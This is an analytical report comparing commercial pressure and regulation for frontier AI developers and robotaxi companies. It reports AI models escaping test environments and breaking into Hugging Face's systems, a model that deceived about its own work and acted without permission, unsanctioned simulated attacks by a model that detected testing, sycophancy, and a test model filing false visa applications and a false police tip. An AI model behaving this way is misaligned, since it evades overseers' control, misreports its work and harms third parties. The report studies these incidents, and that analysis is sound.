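Belonging to Google makes DeepMind's funding safer but may also increase the pressure to release models. Investors were already worried about Google's search business in October 2026, and a company that fears for its main business may rush, as Uber did. Waymo could be more patient because Google did not need robotaxis to protect its advertising revenue.

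Alphabet has some protection against losing the AI race. Its cloud business is due to receive at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, so it will profit from its rival's growth. But it has more reason to hurry than Ford had, since a better model from a rival could take users from Google Search.

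## Has pressure changed what AI developers test and release?

Commercial pressure has probably shortened safety tests at OpenAI, and competition helped persuade Anthropic to drop a promise to pause unilaterally. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a new model that had done badly in safety tests.

The evidence about motives is uneven, as it was at Uber. In the table, pressure counts as documented if the company itself mentioned competitors or the drawbacks of waiting, alleged if insiders or critics say pressure mattered, and inferred if it only fits the circumstances. For the delays, "pressure" means the pressure OpenAI had to resist.

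| Decision | Direction | Evidence of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cuts testing time, reported April 2025 | Haste | Alleged |
| OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky model, April 2025 | Haste | Documented, but OpenAI is not known to have used the clause |
| OpenAI releases an over-flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Haste | Inferred |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Haste | Documented |
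| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra and pauses some training, August 2026 | Restraint | Documented |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | Restraint | Documented |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Restraint | Inferred |

### Testing in days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should become more cautious as its models improved. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

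*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described less thorough tests with fewer resources. With that many sources, the cuts are hard to dismiss, but the reason for them is less certain. The coverage points to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, but testers may not know how managers choose a release date, and they have an obvious reason to want more time.

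OpenAI gave a partial explanation four days later in a new version of its safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning had let the company improve its models with less training than before, so it could release them more often. OpenAI therefore wanted "scalable" tests that would suit "a faster cadence of model deployment," with occasional deeper checks.

This aim is reasonable, since an automated test can do in hours what once took people weeks. But it also suggests that OpenAI was fitting its tests to its release schedule rather than delaying releases when tests took longer.

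Automated tests can make up for lost time only if they cover the right failures. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that keeps working on a hard problem has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The company used these failures to design new tests. The episode supports the testers who wanted more time, although OpenAI did take the time here and found the problem before the public could use the model.

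### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Such a model may encourage a user's anger, delusions or rash decisions.

OpenAI published an account of the mistake on May 2. Its automated tests had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call." OpenAI also thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an existing protection against flattery.

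OpenAI could easily count user approval, as Uber's ATG could count test miles, but not its testers' unease. Approval is also close to what a business wants, since people come back to a product they enjoy. But OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival in its account, so commercial pressure is only an inference. The company may just have trusted its numbers too much. It said it would in future let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good.

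### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

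One clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But a second model can still add risk, because it may be easier to use or reach many more people. OpenAI would have to estimate that extra risk while a competitor was taking its customers. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the least careful developer could still influence how far everyone else's safeguards fall.

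The clause is evidence that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure. OpenAI has not announced any such adjustment, so the clause does not show that the company has given in to that pressure.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the same revision removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the risks the framework treats as critical. The framework now covers only dangers that meet five criteria, including harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation fits these criteria poorly, so OpenAI had a reason for the change that did not depend on rivals, and any commercial motive is an inference.

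In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more basic promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a unilateral 2023 pledge to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company also argued that stopping alone could let less careful developers set the pace.

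Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk.

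This is the clearest case of competition changing a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. The effect on its models is much less clear, since no published evidence identifies a model that Anthropic would have had to stop training under the old policy. But the change removed a safeguard meant for when stopping would be expensive. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research.

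### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's delays in 2026 began after some of its models got out of a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped much of the research in which models could run code or might reach the internet, then checked each project before letting it resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

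Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

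The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not specified them when it published the framework in 2025. In August, OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its strictest security rules while many other projects waited. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and ordinary subscribers were to follow within days.

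OpenAI launched the model 27 days after its first warning. It seems to have decided on many of the safeguards for a Critical model while one was waiting for release, and it also judged whether they were good enough. Deployment pressure could easily influence a decision in those conditions, although no published evidence shows that it did.

Doubts about GPT-6 Astra continued after its launch. On September 28, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may not predict how it behaves in real use. But the institute found that the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

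By then OpenAI had paused again. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access during training, which OpenAI's new controls should have prevented. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient.

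OpenAI responded faster than in July but more slowly than it had planned. Its monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August, OpenAI had set a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, requiring staff to pause the activity immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false (Fortune, 2026). If that rule applied here, OpenAI exceeded the limit by about two hours. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

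On September 28, while this pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, so it presumably had commercial value. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was not reliable enough to release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

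### What the delays cost

OpenAI has not published a price for any of these decisions.

| Delay | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra slowed on August 7 | Launched 27 days later | Unclear, because the original launch date is unknown |
| Some training paused, announced August 18 | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | "Great cost and delays" from new security standards; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
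| Most capable models paused on September 20 | 11 days | A competitive cost, which OpenAI did not quantify |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled on September 28 | Permanent; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | No new model for its developer conference the next day; some users said they would switch to Anthropic |

The monitoring cost will continue after the pauses. Monitoring would add about $20 million to a project that spends $100 million on computing to run models, although OpenAI says the share varies widely. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

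OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2026 is about $45 billion. At that rate, if the September pause had set the whole company back by 11 days, OpenAI would have needed about $1.4 billion more to reach the same point. The actual cost was probably lower, because only part of the research stopped and customers kept paying for existing models.

Fear of rivals may have mattered more than the bill. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI argued that a developer who pauses alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants developers to agree on points at which they must all show that their safeguards work before continuing. This could make it easier for every developer to hold back, but it would also spare OpenAI from losing customers the next time it had to pause.

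### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that safety tests can still stop a release there. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company but thinks no private developer should make such decisions alone. He expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way to make the technology sound impressive, but he also cites signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so that seems unlikely to be the main reason.

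The pauses are weaker evidence of caution because they came after models had escaped OpenAI's controls. Uber also improved its safeguards quickly after someone died. OpenAI acted before any comparable physical harm, but its first round of improvements did not prevent another escape about a month later. OpenAI may have restarted too much work too soon because competitors were still training, or it may instead have missed a weakness that a longer pause would not have revealed. It is therefore only an inference that pressure to resume contributed to the second escape.

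OpenAI didn't make all of its decisions to hold back freely, either. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved one customer at a time. Investors can favor caution too. Staff and investors had both cited safety risks when OpenAI indefinitely postponed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT in March, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (The Daily Perspective, 2026). The article also gives a change of business strategy as a reason, so it is unclear how much the investors' safety concerns mattered.

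After the events of August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that had made OpenAI pause, and that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But eWeek noted that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which its models accessed real organizations during evaluations, so its case for not pausing depends on how serious those incidents were.

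OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star." In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If so, they have stayed in place under commercial pressure for at least a few weeks, but it is too soon to know whether they will last.

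### Dismissals, resignations and disclosure

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

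The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

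Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without seeing the messages or the policy, so commercial pressure remains an allegation.

METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress it, but they may make other employees more guarded with outside investigators. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals was already discouraging open disagreement. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

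Others left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken," and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowing down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

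Robinson's complaint deserves attention because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI presented its test results. But his judgment about culture is not evidence that managers changed a particular test or release. Coxon's broader warning is about whether anyone should be racing to build such systems, so someone could agree with him even if every developer followed its own rules.

Anthropic drew the most prominent outside criticism. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the company's February decision to drop unilateral pauses. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that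 the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but most signers had no inside knowledge of its tests. People with such different views of AI may have signed for different reasons. The charge about racing is the best supported, because Anthropic's prospectus describes a plan to have its models help build better ones. In February, Anthropic argued against stopping on its own. That argument rebuts the charge of hypocrisy only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which the signers deny.

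These disputes only partly resemble Robbie Miller's warning inside Uber. Miller named specific faults in ATG's testing and proposed remedies days before the fatal crash. The OpenAI researchers' published complaints are mainly about their dismissals and the future of outside monitoring, and do not identify a particular danger that managers ignored. ATG's executives also kept their cars on the road after Miller's email, whereas OpenAI had paused training twice before it dismissed the three researchers. The more worrying similarity is that in both cases, people whose job was to notice problems came to believe their employer did not want to hear about them.

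The comparison with Cruise is weaker still. Cruise left the worst part of an accident out of its reports to a federal regulator, while OpenAI invited an outside organization to investigate and let the public read the findings. A closer parallel is OpenAI's handling of an incident in which its agents accessed Australian government medical data. Jackson writes that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. If he is right, that was a serious failure, but warning officials late is different from giving a regulator a false report, and nothing published shows that OpenAI delayed for commercial reasons.

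OpenAI now promises to investigate every safeguard failure, even if nobody was harmed, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞. If employees disagree about whether to publish, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

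## Who could stop a self-driving company, and who can stop an AI developer?

California can take a company's self-driving cars off its roads within days, because nobody may run them there without a state permit. No US law clearly gives an agency the same power over a new AI model, but in June 2026 the federal government got Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and OpenAI to hold one back. The European Union can force a model off its market.

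### Permits, recalls and crash investigations

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the service to the public. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies may test with a safety driver, but only six may test without one. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times as many as cars, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

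California's DMV can also change what an existing permit allows. In November 2025, it extended Waymo's territory to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Under rules the DMV announced in April 2026, local emergency officials can tell companies to keep their cars out of an area. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore the order.

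The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not issue operating permits, but it can make a manufacturer recall vehicles with a safety defect, which for a self-driving car often means changing the software. It also requires companies to report crashes, and it fined Cruise for leaving out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The NTSB investigates serious accidents and can demand evidence, but it can only recommend changes. Because it is independent of NHTSA and the states, it can criticize the regulators as well as the company.

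### How California restricted Waymo

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones, so it stopped the rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software change (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Freeway rides resumed in late July.

The change did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety."

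Waymo said the incidents near Burlingame had caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV seems to have acted on a warning sign before anyone was hurt. Cruise had kept its permits for three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian, partly because the DMV did not know everything that had happened.

The ban was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo could keep serving surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply.

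Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its driverless testing and deployment permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Restricts Waymo Robotaxis from Freeway Driving* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot collect the evidence by running empty cars on those freeways.

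The episode shows why a recall alone may not be enough. Waymo recalled its cars, changed the software and resumed service, and similar incidents followed within four months. The permit let the DMV keep the cars off freeways until it had seen better evidence. But the public did not learn of the ban until a newspaper reported it on November 17, six days after it took effect.

### What Arizona lacked

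In December 2016, before the Tempe crash, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the test permit California required. The state's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company.

Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it began testing. The governor could suspend Uber's testing, and did so about a week after Elaine Herzberg's death, but no state official had asked beforehand how Uber would keep a lone safety driver attentive. A company that disliked one state's rules could test in another.

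In letters sent after its investigation, the NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have a group of experts evaluate it before the state issued a permit. The board also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, which would have made it harder for companies to seek out states with weak rules.

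The NTSB also asked NHTSA, the federal regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. In such a review, NHTSA could have questioned Uber's decision to remove the second safety driver.

The recommendations had limited effect. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary and in June 2021 began requiring crash reports instead, so regulators learn of a weak safeguard only after a crash. Arizona put its rules into law that year but still let companies certify their own compliance. California's 2026 rules, which require a structured safety argument, come closer to what the NTSB wanted, but California already required permits when Herzberg died.

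### State and European laws on frontier AI

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

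The law does not let the state stop a release. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The definition of an incident has gaps too. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some kinds of deception by a model also count. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models might not have qualified.

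New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025, after attempts in Congress to block state AI laws had failed, President Trump ordered several federal agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the federal government can challenge one in court. The Justice Department joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

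The EU AI Act is stronger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if its third-quarter revenue rate held for a year.

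The Commission can remove a model only from the European market. The act also generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. California, by contrast, requires a permit before a self-driving car's first test on a public road.

### How Washington stopped models without a new law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that dangerous models could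 go unreviewed if major developers declined to take part.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This forced Anthropic to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic could not reliably keep foreign users out of a public service.

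OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that opposes the administration on many issues, calls this a licensing system in all but name. The Congressional Research Service, which advises both parties, also says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. In a CNBC story carried by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

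The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, but its legal authority to do so routinely is doubtful. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorized it. Export controls are also unsuited to many dangers because they concern who abroad can obtain a technology, so they would not obviously apply to a model that misled its American users.

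Developers also have little idea what they must do to satisfy the government, whereas a self-driving company can read California's requirements before it applies for a permit. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that relies on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, so a company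 that missed the deadline would apparently not be breaking the law.

The administration took a firmer line on incidents after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 false visa applications to the State Department. Another false submission, a tip about a murder, went to the Philadelphia police. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional," but it did not say how it would punish a company that failed to report one (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

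### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give the government clearer powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to California's permit system because it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check models.

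The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before employees or the public used them. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer.

Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research, so the bill's limits on that research could take effect too late.

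| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Can the government halt a release? | Who must report incidents? | Who investigates or tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Frontier developers, to the state | No dedicated investigator; attorney general enforces the law |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No | Large developers, to the state | No accident investigator; new office oversees developers |
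| EU AI Act | In force for these models | Yes, within the EU | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes | Developers, under the July version | Independent organizations test models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes; approval needed first | Unclear | Independent organizations test models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Unclear | Government evaluators test models |

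The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included incident reports and independent audits but would have replaced differing state rules with a national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision keeps stronger state laws in place.

None of the laws now in force creates an independent accident investigator like the NTSB. The EU's AI Office can investigate, but it also supervises the models it would be examining and might be reluctant to find fault with its own supervision. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but companies can choose which investigator to invite and whether to invite one at all.

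### What lawsuits can do

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even where no regulator can stop the company, but it did not threaten the self-driving companies' survival. Cruise reportedly settled with the woman its car dragged for about as much as it was losing each day. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so the criminal penalty fell on her, although the NTSB had also blamed decisions by Uber's managers.

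OpenAI faces a broader legal threat from users and families who have sued it over harm they blame on ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicide. Plaintiffs in other suits allege that it reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI has since added parental controls and other protections for young users. Some plaintiffs want the court to order changes to the product as well as damages.

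A large damages award could make OpenAI more willing to delay a release. When it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it trusted users' approval over its testers' unease. Ignoring that unease becomes more expensive if companies have to pay for the harm the flattery causes. But a lawsuit may take years, and OpenAI can release several models in one year. A court can order a company to change a product before the lawsuit ends, though it usually needs evidence of harm or a broken law first.

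People outside the company may also struggle to recover their losses. If a model breaks into someone's computer, that person may have to prove the developer was careless, using evidence that only the developer holds. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Would a permit make developers more careful?

When a company can lose its permit, its investors have a financial reason to care about safety. Cruise paid little in fines and compensation, but it used an estimated $2.4 billion in cash between its suspension and GM's decision to stop funding it. An investor who expected that outcome could reasonably have funded a slower launch.

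Frontier AI developers could lose far more than self-driving companies. Anthropic's compute commitments for the 12 months from September 2026 come to nearly $200 million a day, and it would still owe most of that money if a government suspended all its models.

The same threat can lead a company to hide its mistakes. Suppose reporting a fault would bring a suspension costing the company $100 million, while hiding it would bring one costing $1.2 billion if regulators found out. An executive who cared only about money would hide the fault if the chance of discovery were below about 8%. If an honest report led only to a restriction costing $20 million, the executive would hide the fault only if that chance were below about 2%.

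Cruise may have been tempted to stay silent because it wanted the DMV's permission to expand. But this was a bad risk, because city officials had already seen the full video.

AI incidents can be harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic's test model sent its visa applications in May and August, but the company didn't discover the incidents until late September and told the State Department in October. Nothing published suggests that the department had already identified the applications as the work of an AI model. A regulator that depended on such reports would need a way to check them, such as access to the developer's records. Otherwise, companies could benefit from not looking very hard for incidents.

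Smaller penalties for companies that report incidents honestly would reduce the temptation to hide them, but would also worry investors less. Waymo lost permission to drive on California freeways in November, and in December it was still discussing a share sale at a higher valuation than in February. That restriction is a serious warning because the DMV can also take away the rest of Waymo's California service.

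Federal control over AI releases is a weaker incentive for safety because the government has not published its tests. Investors cannot tell which safety work would protect a developer from another order like the one Anthropic received. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use this power to favor friendly companies. If executives believe that, they may put more effort into pleasing the White House than into making their models safe.

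## How do AI models differ from self-driving cars in ways that matter here?

A robotaxi has to be very reliable before it can earn money, and its failures happen on public streets. An AI model can earn money while it still makes frequent mistakes, can reach a huge number of people on its first day, and may do harm that nobody traces back to it. Most of these differences increase the pressure on AI developers to deploy.

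| Difference | Robotaxi | AI model | Effect on deployment pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability needed to earn money | Very high | Low for many uses | Mixed: survival depends less on one launch, but there is less reason to wait |
| Visibility of harm | A crash has a time and a place | Often scattered, delayed or disputed | Raises it |
| Speed of spread | City by city | Potentially every user at once | Raises it |
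| Baseline for safety | Human crash rates | None for the gravest risks | Raises it |
| Value before release | Little beyond test data | Can speed up the developer's research | Lowers pressure to sell the model, raises pressure to use it internally |
| Worst feared harm | A fatal crash, after which the company can fix the fault | A catastrophe that nobody could reverse | Should lower it, but may do so only weakly |

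### Cummings's lessons, three years later

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that self-driving software and language models work on the same principles. Both make statistical guesses, whether about the next turn of the wheel or the next word, so she expected them to fail in similar ways.

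Her first lesson was that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find. Cruise's accident that October fits this lesson, because its engineers had written a rule for pulling over that didn't account for a person under the car. Her second was that AI fails in ways people don't foresee. She pointed to cars that brake hard for no obvious reason, and to language models that give a different answer when someone reorders the words in a question.

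Cummings's third lesson, that statistical guesses cannot replace judgment when a situation is uncertain, has held up less well. Her example was a Cruise car that stopped in the path of an oncoming car during a left turn in June 2022, after wrongly predicting that the other car would turn too. But a car can lack human judgment and still be safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles.

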